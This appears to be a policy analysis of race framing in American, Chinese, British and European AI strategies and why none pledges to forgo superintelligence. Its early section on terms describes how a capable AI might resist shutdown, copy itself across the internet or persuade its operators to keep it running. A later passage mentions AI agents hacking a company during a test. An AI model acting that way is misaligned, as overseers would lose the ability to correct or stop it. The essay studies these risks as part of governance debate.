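# Race framing in national AI strategies and the absence of pledges not to build superintelligence

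## What a pledge to forgo superintelligence would be, and three explanations for its absence

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No one has built it yet, but several leading AI companies have made it their stated goal. Since October 2025, scientists, former officials and legislators have asked governments to prohibit it. The United States, China, the United Kingdom and the European Union have not pledged to forgo it, not even conditionally, such as by promising to wait until people can reliably control it.

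Over the same years, governments have come to describe AI as a race. The White House titled its July 2025 strategy *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. This framing seems likely to be connected to the absence of pledges, because a government that tells its public it must win a race will find it awkward to announce that it is going to stop. But officials may have other reasons for not making a pledge, which would hold even if nobody described AI as a race. In that case, the framing explains little by itself.

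### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, is a lower threshold than superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. They also explain why the step from AGI to superintelligence might be quick. AI systems already do much of the engineering for new ones. If each generation helps build a better one with little or no human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement, each improvement could speed up the next. Other researchers dispute this, and the approach could turn out to be slow. Still, a government that waits for AGI before deciding about superintelligence may have little time to decide.

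Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Rendall and colleagues trace the danger to how AI is trained. Developers reward a system for its behaviour but know little about why it behaves that way, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour until circumstances change. Almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to resist shutdown, because it cannot pursue the goal once it is off. A superintelligent system might copy itself across the internet or persuade its operators to leave it running. Rendall and colleagues do not say this is inevitable, but they argue that the only chance to stop such a system comes before it reaches superintelligence. This helps explain why campaigners want limits on building superintelligence, not just rules on its use.

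Race framing presents AI development as a contest between states that one will win and the others will lose. President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, is a pure example. Race framing differs from ordinary economic competition, in which a government can want a strong AI industry, as it might want a strong car industry, without treating a rival's success as its own defeat.

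The word "superintelligence" has recently become ambiguous in American usage. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Trump announced a new name for AI. The News International's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban superintelligent AI, create federal AI agency* (2026) gives the name as "superintelligence", while Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) spells it "Super Intelligence". The name covers all AI, including chatbots. An American official who speaks of leading the world in "super intelligence" may therefore only mean leading it in AI, and the phrase alone is not evidence that the official believes in or wants machines far beyond human ability.

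### What a state could promise

A restraint pledge is a state's public commitment not to build a specified kind of AI and not to let others build it under its jurisdiction. Private companies do most AI development, so a pledge that bound only government laboratories would leave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google free to continue.

A state could renounce superintelligence permanently. Nobody would then have to judge whether some condition had been met, but the state would give up the benefits for good, even if researchers later solved the problem of control. The nearest example is a bill proposed by two American lawmakers, which Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, describes as a permanent ban. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, include any system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range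 of tasks. That is closer to AGI than to superintelligence, and a few researchers hold that AGI has already arrived. A government could therefore reject a ban with this definition without revealing its attitude to far more powerful systems.

A state could make a weaker commitment to stop work on superintelligence, or not resume it, until control is reliable. The difficulty would then be settling who decides that control is reliable, and by what test.

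In a reciprocal halt, a state binds itself only if its rivals do the same, so it needs a way to check on them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) draft an agreement under which states would cap the computation used to train a model, track AI chips, verify their use, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. They centre the agreement on verification because the parties would not trust one another. They believe it would work if states adopted it today, but concede that new methods of developing AI could weaken it and that the political will for it does not exist.

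A common objection to a reciprocal halt is that some country will stay outside, and that no leader will give up a lead if a less careful country could then overtake it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which works on such agreements at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies that a halt does not need every country. A coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and deter development elsewhere. This argument depends on the coalition's control of the hardware, but Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will in the long run let people build superintelligence on widely available machines.

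Instead of pledging to forgo superintelligence, governments have so far promised that AI will stay "under human control". On 9 November 2026, nine governments, including those of the United Kingdom, France, Japan and Canada, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States and China did not sign. The signatories name loss of control as a risk, and the developers among them commit to mechanisms for shutting down their models, even during training. Yet the signatories begin by affirming a shared interest in building advanced AI, and they set no limit on how capable it may become. A shutdown mechanism is a safeguard for a system that already exists, and it would be most likely to fail if that system were superintelligent.

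The signatories in Paris did not conclude that a promise to keep AI under control rules out building superintelligence for now, but one could argue that it does. If AI must stay under control and nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence, a government that means what it says should not allow anyone to build it yet.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a halt until control is reliable is the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The statement calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it will be developed safely and kept controllable, and the public strongly supports building it. The prohibition would therefore cover even a superintelligence that scientists could control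 if it lacked that public support.

Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Prince Harry and Meghan, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon among the first signatories. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatures and thought the signatories were the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute has since put the total at almost 65,000, including eight Nobel laureates. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao signed, as did Steve Wozniak of Apple and some employees of the leading AI companies. So did the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen and seven former members of Congress from both parties. Support for a halt therefore comes from more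 than one political camp, but the politicians the institute singles out had all left office, so none of them could commit a state to anything.

The Statement is also very short, and does not cover who would judge the scientific consensus, how anyone would check compliance, or what willing countries should do if another refused.

No major state has pledged to forgo superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that when more than 70 members of the British parliament asked for a ban, the government replied that this was not the right approach. According to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), Trump used an appearance at the UN to reject any international scheme to govern AI.

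No smaller state appears to have made the pledge either. The closest approach is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published in September and leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission signed. The signatories ask for testing, common standards and perhaps a new international institution, but none undertakes to abstain. Pope Leo XIV, who heads the Vatican state, has gone further in tone, but he has appealed to others rather than made a pledge for the Vatican. Wysocki (2026) writes in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’* that Leo was talking about a pause long before the alarm of that September. Silverman (2026) reports in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* that in October Leo valued a reliable system that serves people above a very powerful one whose consequences nobody can foresee or control. His practical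 request on that occasion concerned autonomous weapons.

The lack of a pledge from smaller states is a small piece of evidence that the wish to win is not the whole explanation. Most of them have no prospect of winning a race to superintelligence and would give up little by renouncing it. Some may think a pledge from a country without a leading AI company would look empty. Others may worry about losing access to the technology; the leaders who signed the September call asked that stronger oversight not widen the gap between countries in how much they benefit from AI.

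### Three explanations

The first possible explanation is strategic calculation. A government believes that superintelligence is possible, and either wants it or wants to keep it from others. Some analysts think the first state to build it could dominate the rest, for instance by finding a rival's missile submarines or building a perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, expects countermeasures to defeat such efforts. A government that calculates in this way may still recognise the danger. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the danger was itself a reason to move fast, since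 a country with a healthy lead could spend part of it on safety.

A government can also want to deny superintelligence to others without wanting to dominate them. This can happen through what international relations scholars call a security dilemma. One state takes a step to protect itself. A second state cannot be sure that the step is defensive, so it feels threatened and responds in kind. The first state then takes that response as proof that it was right to worry. Both end up less safe, though each would have preferred that neither had begun.

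AI lends itself to a security dilemma. Inspectors can count planes and missiles, but an AI model's abilities are hard to measure, so two governments may disagree widely about who is ahead. If recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into a decisive one, waiting for better information also becomes dangerous. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and they fear that American talk of a race could push it into one. If the two countries are in a security dilemma, both would gain from a reciprocal halt that they could verify. If one of them wants superintelligence for the power it would bring, it will reject such a halt.

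Disbelief is a simpler explanation. A government that thinks superintelligence is fiction, or a problem for the distant future, sees nothing to renounce. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction until they have concrete experience of it. Such doubts were not unusual a few years ago. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, which was many elections away. Estimates have fallen quickly since then. Officials who expect superintelligence but doubt that anyone would lose control of it have a reason to build it, so their case is one of strategic calculation, though it is easy to confuse with disbelief.

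Fear of signalling weakness could keep a government that might prefer restraint from being the first to say so. An offer to stop could look like an admission that it is losing, encourage its rivals to press on, and let domestic opponents accuse it of surrender. Something similar may have happened at a summit on military AI, where neither the United States nor China joined a 20-point declaration on matters such as human oversight of weapons. Officials there told Capacity, a trade publication, that countries did not want to weaken their competitive edge. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each party does better for itself by not cooperating, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The episode is weak evidence for this explanation, because the declaration was about weapons, and a concern for competitive edge could just as easily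 reflect a realistic estimate of losses as a fear of looking weak.

The three explanations lead to different expectations.

| Evidence | Strategic calculation | Disbelief | Fear of signalling weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy documents | Superintelligence appears as a prize or a threat | Little or nothing on superintelligence; AI appears as an industry and a tool | Risks appear, next to assurances of national strength |
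| Answers to direct questions | "Our rivals would get there first" | "This is speculation", or a turn to present-day harms | Evasion in public, more interest in private |
| Conduct | Heavy spending on the most capable models; strict limits on chips for rivals | Spending on adoption and growth; chips sold like other goods | Quiet safety work and back-channel talks |
| Reaction to new evidence of danger | Greater effort, unless the winner too seems likely to lose control | A change of policy as belief changes | Private alarm; a public change only after someone else has moved |

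Some observations fit more than one explanation. A strategy that does not mention superintelligence may come from officials who do not believe in it, or from officials who prefer to keep their aims private. Governments' reactions to new evidence should distinguish the explanations better. Such evidence emerged in summer 2026 when, as Aguirre recounts, AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during a test run by OpenAI. A government that had made no pledge only because it did not believe in superintelligence should then have begun to reconsider. Different explanations may also hold for different countries, or for different officials within one government.

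### Race framing as a justification

It is also possible that officials use race framing only to defend policies they already want for other reasons, such as economic growth or the interests of the AI industry. The Trump administration has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" in order to win, and a government that already disliked regulation would find the race a convenient justification. Rendall and colleagues point out that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. They compare it with past cases in which groups that had inside information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", though they add that some of those actors probably believe it.

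If this is right, talk of a race should be strongest where it helps an industry and should fade where a real race would reduce that industry's sales. Rendall and colleagues see a sign of this fading in the repeated loosening of American export controls, which lets Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government set on winning would be unlikely to supply its rival with such chips, though defenders could answer that the sales keep China dependent on American suppliers.

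Which explanation is correct affects whether dropping the race framing would make a pledge more likely. If officials refuse a pledge because it would hurt growth, they will go on refusing after they stop talking about a race. But if the framing shapes what they believe about their rivals, dropping it could make a reciprocal halt easier to discuss.

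## What the American strategy documents say

Three days after returning to office, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order made it American policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It directed agencies to review everything they had done under Joe Biden's 2023 AI order, which Trump had already rescinded, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of that goal. It also gave three senior advisers 180 days to write an action plan for achieving the policy.

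The order had already set the aim of American dominance in AI, and the advisers had to work out how to achieve it. The order did not require them to consider whether some kinds of AI were too dangerous to build, so what they left out may partly reflect their instructions.

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It carries the names of Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. The administration has since added to the Plan but does not appear to have replaced it.

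### A race without a finishing line

The Plan opens by claiming that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial ...". The White House argues that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It compares this race to the space race, which the United States won, and calls it "imperative" that the country and its allies win again. Rubio went further, calling winning "non-negotiable" in the press release, *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (The White House, 2025).

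Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, takes the rival to be China, which is surely right, although the plan's introduction mentions only "competitors". The plan later describes China as a country that expanded its electricity grid while America's stagnated, and as a source of censored models and unwelcome influence in international bodies.

What the United States is racing to win is less obvious than whom it is racing against. An AI ecosystem consists of chips, data centres, models, applications and the customers who build on them. A country could have the largest ecosystem without building superintelligence, or build superintelligence first and still have fewer customers. Nothing in the Plan's opening depends on reaching a particular level of capability before anyone else.

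This makes the space race an awkward comparison. That race had an obvious finish, a landing on the Moon, and NASA cancelled the last planned landings soon after reaching it. In the Plan, Trump asks the country to "achieve and maintain" unchallenged dominance. Maintaining a lead has no finish, so a government never reaches the point where it has won and can slow down. The rivals in the space race also renounced one dangerous part of the contest while they were still competing. In 1967, two years before the first landing, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed by treaty not to put nuclear weapons in orbit.

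### From the race to the measures

The Plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

Under the first pillar, the White House proposes to ask businesses and the public which federal rules hinder AI, and to have agencies revise or repeal those that hinder it unnecessarily. Agencies that fund AI work would consider a state's AI regulations when awarding money. The government would also review the Federal Trade Commission's investigations from the Biden years, in case they unduly burden AI. Much of the rest of the pillar concerns adoption. The advisers think slow uptake by large organisations holds AI back more than any shortage of models does, and they want a "try-first" culture across American industry.

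The second pillar, with the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!", follows from the comparison with China's grid. Data centres need a lot of power, so the government would exempt some of their construction from environmental review, open federal land to them and stop power plants from closing too early.

Under the third pillar, the United States would export its whole range of AI technology, from chips to applications, to any country willing to join its "AI alliance", because customers it failed to supply would turn to its rivals. It would also tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. American diplomats at the United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and similar bodies would resist "burdensome regulations", vague codes of conduct and Chinese companies' attempts to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The White House supports cooperation among "like-minded nations", but these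 do not include China, whose cooperation would be most needed for a reciprocal halt to superintelligence.

The race matters more to some measures in America's AI Action Plan than to others. Export alliances and the contest over international bodies make little sense without a rival, but deregulation could be justified without one. The plan supports deregulation by quoting Vice President Vance, who said in Paris that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyse a promising technology. Neither reason involves a foreign competitor, which is some evidence that the race adds urgency to a policy the administration would have followed anyway.

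### How restraint becomes a cost without a benefit

The section on regulation shows the reasoning most clearly. The White House writes that to keep global leadership in AI, the private sector "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". It says that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" and that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage".

The advisers argue that America must keep its lead because the leader collects the benefits, that private companies produce this lead, and that rules put it at risk by slowing companies down. They do not mention what Biden hoped to prevent, so they have nothing to weigh against the harm of slowing companies down. The proposed consultation would likewise ask the public which rules hinder AI, but not which rules protect people.

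The advisers object to rules that hinder AI "unnecessarily" and accept that states may pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", so they concede that some restraint is worthwhile. But their only test for telling a prudent law from an onerous one is its effect on innovation.

By this reasoning, a pledge not to build superintelligence would be a very bad rule. It would stop American companies from pursuing their most ambitious goal, which is about as heavy a burden as a rule could impose. Its main benefit would be a lower risk of losing control of AI, a risk the Plan does not list. Anyone who accepted the Plan's account as complete would have to reject even a conditional pledge.

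The advisers did not mention that a superintelligent system might escape the control of whoever built it, and this omission arguably matters more than their belief in a race. If they had included that risk, they could still have believed in the race, but winning it might have been worse than losing. They would have had to weigh the danger of losing the race against the danger of losing control, and the choice to race would no longer have been obvious.

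### Testing, interpretability and the dangers the Plan covers

The Plan does not use the terms AGI, superintelligence or loss of control. It comes closest to these subjects in a section on interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability research studies how a model arrives at its outputs. The White House acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". Frontier systems are the most capable ones at a given time. Engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict.

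The advisers are concerned that unpredictable AI systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. They propose a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency so that the country can use AI to its "fullest potential" in such work. They treat the poor understanding of these systems as an obstacle to using AI, while campaigners for a halt treat it as a reason to delay building more capable AI. The research could still help anyone who later had to control a much more powerful system.

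The Plan also supports evaluations, which test what a model can do and how reliably. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, would work with developers to test frontier models for national security risks. The Plan says such models may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and it calls for checks for hidden backdoors in foreign systems. These dangers come from hostile people and states. The Plan sets no threshold at which a bad test result would oblige a company to stop.

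The White House is stricter about biology. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers, and the government would enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". So the administration is willing to impose requirements when a danger seems concrete and the burden falls on someone other than an AI developer. This is equally consistent with the administration not believing in loss of control and with it deferring to AI companies.

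Other passages also suggest the advisers think of AI as a tool. The advisers promise that AI will improve Americans' lives by complementing their work, not replacing it. By definition, AGI could do most cognitive work, so anyone who expected it soon could not make that promise with much confidence, though a politician might make it anyway. The government's web summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, adds that growth, jobs and scientific advances ultimately come from the uses of technology.

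But some of the measures would also make sense if the government expected superintelligence and chose not to mention it. Under these measures, the United States must have "the most powerful AI systems in the world", and its intelligence agencies should collect information on foreign frontier projects. The country should also fund research into new approaches that could transform what AI can do, and build data centres that can withstand attacks by the most capable states, partly because future systems may have "vastly expanded capabilities".

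### AGI and loss of control in earlier documents

The advisers had precedents for naming AGI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It described AGI as matching or exceeding people in every cognitive domain and surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, a description close to that of superintelligence. The Commission wanted the government to give AI, cloud and data-centre companies multi-year contracts and their supplies the highest defence priority.

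The Commission is unusually open about its strategic aim, which is to build powerful AI before China does. However, it can only advise, and the White House did not adopt its goal. The Plan leaves the development of AI to private companies, whereas the original Manhattan Project was a secret programme under military command.

Loss of control also appeared in earlier official language. Biden began his 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (The White House), by describing AI's potential for "both promise and peril". He required companies developing the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and he defined such models partly by the possibility that they would evade human control through deception. The OECD (2026) describes Executive Order 14179 as a fundamental reorientation away from this concern with risks and safeguards.

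Yet Biden did not pledge to forgo superintelligence either. His national security memorandum of October 2024 made it an objective for the United States to lead the world in developing safe and trustworthy AI. His administration recognised the danger, and its language was much milder than the race language of 2025, but it still promised no limit on what companies could build. This is evidence that the race language is not the only reason for the missing pledge.

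### From the Plan to "super intelligence"

Trump kept the race premise in the orders that followed. In November 2025 he launched the Genesis Mission with an order that describes a "race for global technology dominance" (reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, 2025). Although the order also invokes the Manhattan Project, its purpose is to speed up scientific research with AI, not to build AGI. The National Security Strategy, published that December, lists AI, biotechnology and quantum computing as fields in which American technology and standards should lead the world.

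A second December text, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (The White House, 2025), extended the argument against regulation to state laws. Trump wrote that leadership in AI would promote American "dominance across many domains", and he set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Less than five months earlier, his advisers had written that the federal government should not interfere with prudent state laws.

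The largest change came on 2 June 2026 with the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. In it, Trump acknowledged that advanced AI makes the country stronger "but also introduce[s] new national security considerations". The order provides for a classified process to measure how good models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

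The scheme is voluntary, and the White House adds that nothing in that part of the order authorises compulsory licences or permits for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models. A government that promised to forgo superintelligence would need some power to stop private developers. Trump made clear that he was not claiming that power here, though Congress could still create a licensing system.

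The order also built on existing policy. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that CAISI already tested models before release under voluntary agreements, a practice that began under Biden. The fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026) presents the order as a continuation of the Plan. Officials responded to a new danger, cyberattacks, by adding tests, but kept "global AI dominance" as their aim. Because the order was a response to cyberattacks, it gives little indication of how they would respond to evidence that people were losing control of AI.

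In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence", but the legal definition stayed the same (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). An official website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, says that America "is in a race for Super Intelligence" and intends to win. The site uses the new name to mean AI, since its claim that whoever builds "the largest SI ecosystem" will set global standards is the Plan's opening argument with "SI" in place of "AI". The initiatives it advertises include AI lessons for schoolchildren and a student competition.

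### The argument that a lead buys safety

Defenders of the American strategy can answer that leadership is a safety measure. The White House makes a modest version of this case in the Plan. It argues that because American models are ahead, their risks are likely to be a "preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon possess. Testing them gives the government early warning, which a country that was behind would lack.

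Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* made a more ambitious case, arguing that racing now would make restraint possible later. He expected AI to improve very quickly once it could do AI research, and thought that making it safe would be hardest during that period. He argued that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it could spend an extra six months on safety and still lead by 18 months, whereas a two-month lead would be too short to allow a pause. He also thought that a clear American lead could persuade rivals to accept an agreement, since they would no longer expect to win.

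The argument is coherent, but it works only if the United States eventually uses its lead to pause, and the American documents make no provision for that. They do not specify how large a lead would be enough, what finding would trigger a pause, or who could order one. A president who wanted to pause would also face the Plan's current objection to regulation, that slowing down helps competitors, and this objection would be strongest when the most powerful systems were within reach.

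The American lead is also hard to treat as a national possession because it belongs to several competing companies. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are only weeks apart, none of them can safely slow down, even if the country is a year ahead, because a domestic competitor would overtake it. The government could solve this by making them all pause together, but that would require a kind of binding rule that the White House has so far declined to impose on developers.

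China may also speed up if it sees the United States pulling ahead, so the effort to gain time could leave both countries with less of it. Aschenbrenner's defenders can reply that China may speed up whatever the United States does, and that a country in second place has no time to spare. This reply is weaker if China is not racing towards superintelligence. No one knows how long it would take to learn to control superintelligence, and a two-year lead would not help much if it took ten years.

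The Plan is a poor fit for Aschenbrenner's strategy. He wanted AI companies to guard their secrets far more closely, since a lead is worthless if China can steal it. The White House proposes better security, but it also encourages companies to release open-weight models, which anyone in the world can download and modify. That helps American technology become the global standard, but it gives away part of the technical lead. The policy makes sense for a government that wants the largest ecosystem, but it would be a strange way to protect a lead meant to provide time for safety work.

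### Motive and the limits of official texts

Official documents are good evidence of what a government has ordered and which reasons it is willing to give in public, but much weaker evidence of why something is missing. The Plan may omit superintelligence out of disbelief or secrecy, or because the advisers kept to their instructions, which were about dominance.

In the June 2026 order, Trump asks for 30 days of access to new models. An earlier draft put the period at 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed the signing, saying that he disliked "certain aspects" of the order. The postponement reportedly followed calls from technology leaders and from Sacks, who had by then left his post as AI adviser (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing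 AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

The signed order does not mention those calls. Sacks and the others may have argued that delay would help China, hurt growth or burden their companies, and any of these arguments could have led to the same 30 days. Comparing the United States with other countries can help distinguish between these explanations. If race framing keeps restraint out of American strategy, governments that rely less on that framing should leave more room for restraint in their own strategies.

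## What the Chinese, British and European strategy documents say

China, the United Kingdom and the European Union rely less than the United States does on the idea of a race with one winner. This section compares the goal each one sets, whether it describes a race and against whom, whether it mentions superintelligence or loss of control, and whether it would limit how capable AI may become.

### China's goal: AI in every industry

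In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It called AI a new focus of international competition and set out three stages: keeping pace with the leading countries by 2020, making major breakthroughs by 2025, and becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan describes a kind of race, though a country can become the main centre of innovation without shutting others out. *Intelligent everything*, from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, treats China's 2025 policies as a continuation of this plan.

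The later policies put much more weight on using AI. In August 2025 the State Council issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually known as "AI Plus". It covers areas including crop breeding, elder care, paperwork in government services and carbon markets. It aims for more than 70% of the relevant users to have new smart devices and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and for China to be a fully "smart society" by 2035. The State Council wants China to "take the lead" in integrating AI in this way but does not name a rival, and it calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity".

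The risks it lists are the opacity of models, hallucinations (false outputs that appear factual) and algorithmic bias. These are problems with using AI in places such as hospitals and banks. It does not mention AGI, superintelligence or loss of control, and it sets no limit on capability. The State Council wants AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", but in Chinese technology policy "controllable" often describes technology that foreign suppliers cannot cut off, so the word alone is poor evidence of concern about losing control of AI.

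A month earlier, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, the government had published a Global AI Governance Action Plan for a foreign audience. It proposes cooperation on infrastructure, open-source models, technical standards, safety and help for developing countries, with the United Nations as the main forum. It calls on states to assess risks and respond in proportion, but again sets no limit on AI capabilities.

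Chinese state media go further and reject the idea of a race. Writing in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, Huan Yu Ping (2026) urged countries to discard "the narrow thinking of zero-sum games". This position is partly self-interested, because Washington restricts China's access to the best chips on the grounds that AI is a contest. Chinese writers also use competitive language when it suits them. *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (Zhou, 2026) describes an escalating "model race" and says that the major countries all see AI as high ground to seize.

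### AGI in the Five-Year Plan

In March 2026, China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy from 2026 to 2030. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that this is the first five-year plan since the current kind of AI became popular and the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips.

In the 15th Five-Year Plan, China's planners say they will "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", in Zilan Qian's translation in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. According to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), no major Chinese national policy document had mentioned AGI before.

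In an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one participant objects that the same Chinese phrase has been in official plans since 2017, and that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" may be the better translation. Another says the planners gave the subject less than half a sentence in about 140 pages. Qian accepts the milder translation for 2017 but not for 2026, because the new plan lists "general-purpose large models" separately. Qian's reading seems stronger, since the planners would have little reason to name the same thing twice.

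Even so, exploring a path to AGI is very different from racing to build it. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is interested in AGI but has not organised policy around its arrival. The plan's executive summary does not mention AGI. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* also finds that Beijing prioritises broad deployment over an exclusive focus on the frontier. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the central government's tone on AI "remarkably subdued".

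The plan is ambitious about technology in general. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports a promise of "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields. Many researchers now see a more confident China. Five years earlier, the researcher Meicen Sun recalls in the article, Chinese science policymakers still thought of themselves as catching up and mainly did not want to fall too far behind the United States.

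Chinese scientists also mean something different by AGI than American laboratories usually do. In Qian's account, the American companies expect to reach AGI through recursive self-improvement in software, while many Chinese researchers think that human-level intelligence needs contact with the physical world. They would first build a model that can see as well as read, then teach it to predict how its surroundings respond to its actions, and then give it a robot body and train it further on the results of the robot's actions. This loop would be much slower than one that runs entirely in software, so officials who share this view have less reason to expect a sudden jump to superintelligence or to consider renouncing it now.

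Qian also gives a reason to distrust official vocabulary. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that recorded how AI agents used tools and fed the records back into training. It reported that the system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The laboratory presented the work in terms of AI Plus and did not mention recursive self-improvement, although many specialists would call it an attempt at that. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers see as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The strategy documents are therefore better evidence of what Beijing is asking for than of what Chinese laboratories are building.

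### Loss of control in Chinese official texts

In September 2025, weeks after AI Plus, a standards committee working under China's internet regulator issued version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance rather than law. The framework lists preventing loss of control among its principles and recommends emergency mechanisms for stopping a system. It grades risks by how intelligent a system is, where it is used and how widely. More capable systems therefore call for more care, but the framework does not prohibit any level of capability.

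One part of the Chinese state was writing about hallucinations while another wrote about AI escaping human control. The safety officials had not persuaded the economic planners to change their targets, and may not have tried.

By late 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency that coordinates AI Plus, was talking about safety too. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official there, promised faster AI legislation. Phoenix's *China Fits AI With a "Safety Valve"* (2026) reports that the agency wants safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems, and wants developers to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. In the same statement Wang offered companies transition periods, guidance to make compliance easier, and regulatory sandboxes, in which they can test products under looser rules. Wang also said that China would keep encouraging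 openness in AI.

In remarks carried by Sina Finance's *AI Safety Challenges Need All Countries to Face Them Together* (2026), Wang argued that no single company, industry or country could solve the problem of AI safety, and proposed that governments coordinate their warnings and responses. The agency had made a similar promise on 31 July, according to IT Home's *China to Speed Up the Artificial Intelligence Law* (2026). In November, Caixin's Chinese edition noted in *China to Speed Up Basic, Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) that the country still had no national law devoted to AI. Nothing in the agency's outline would stop a company from building a more capable model.

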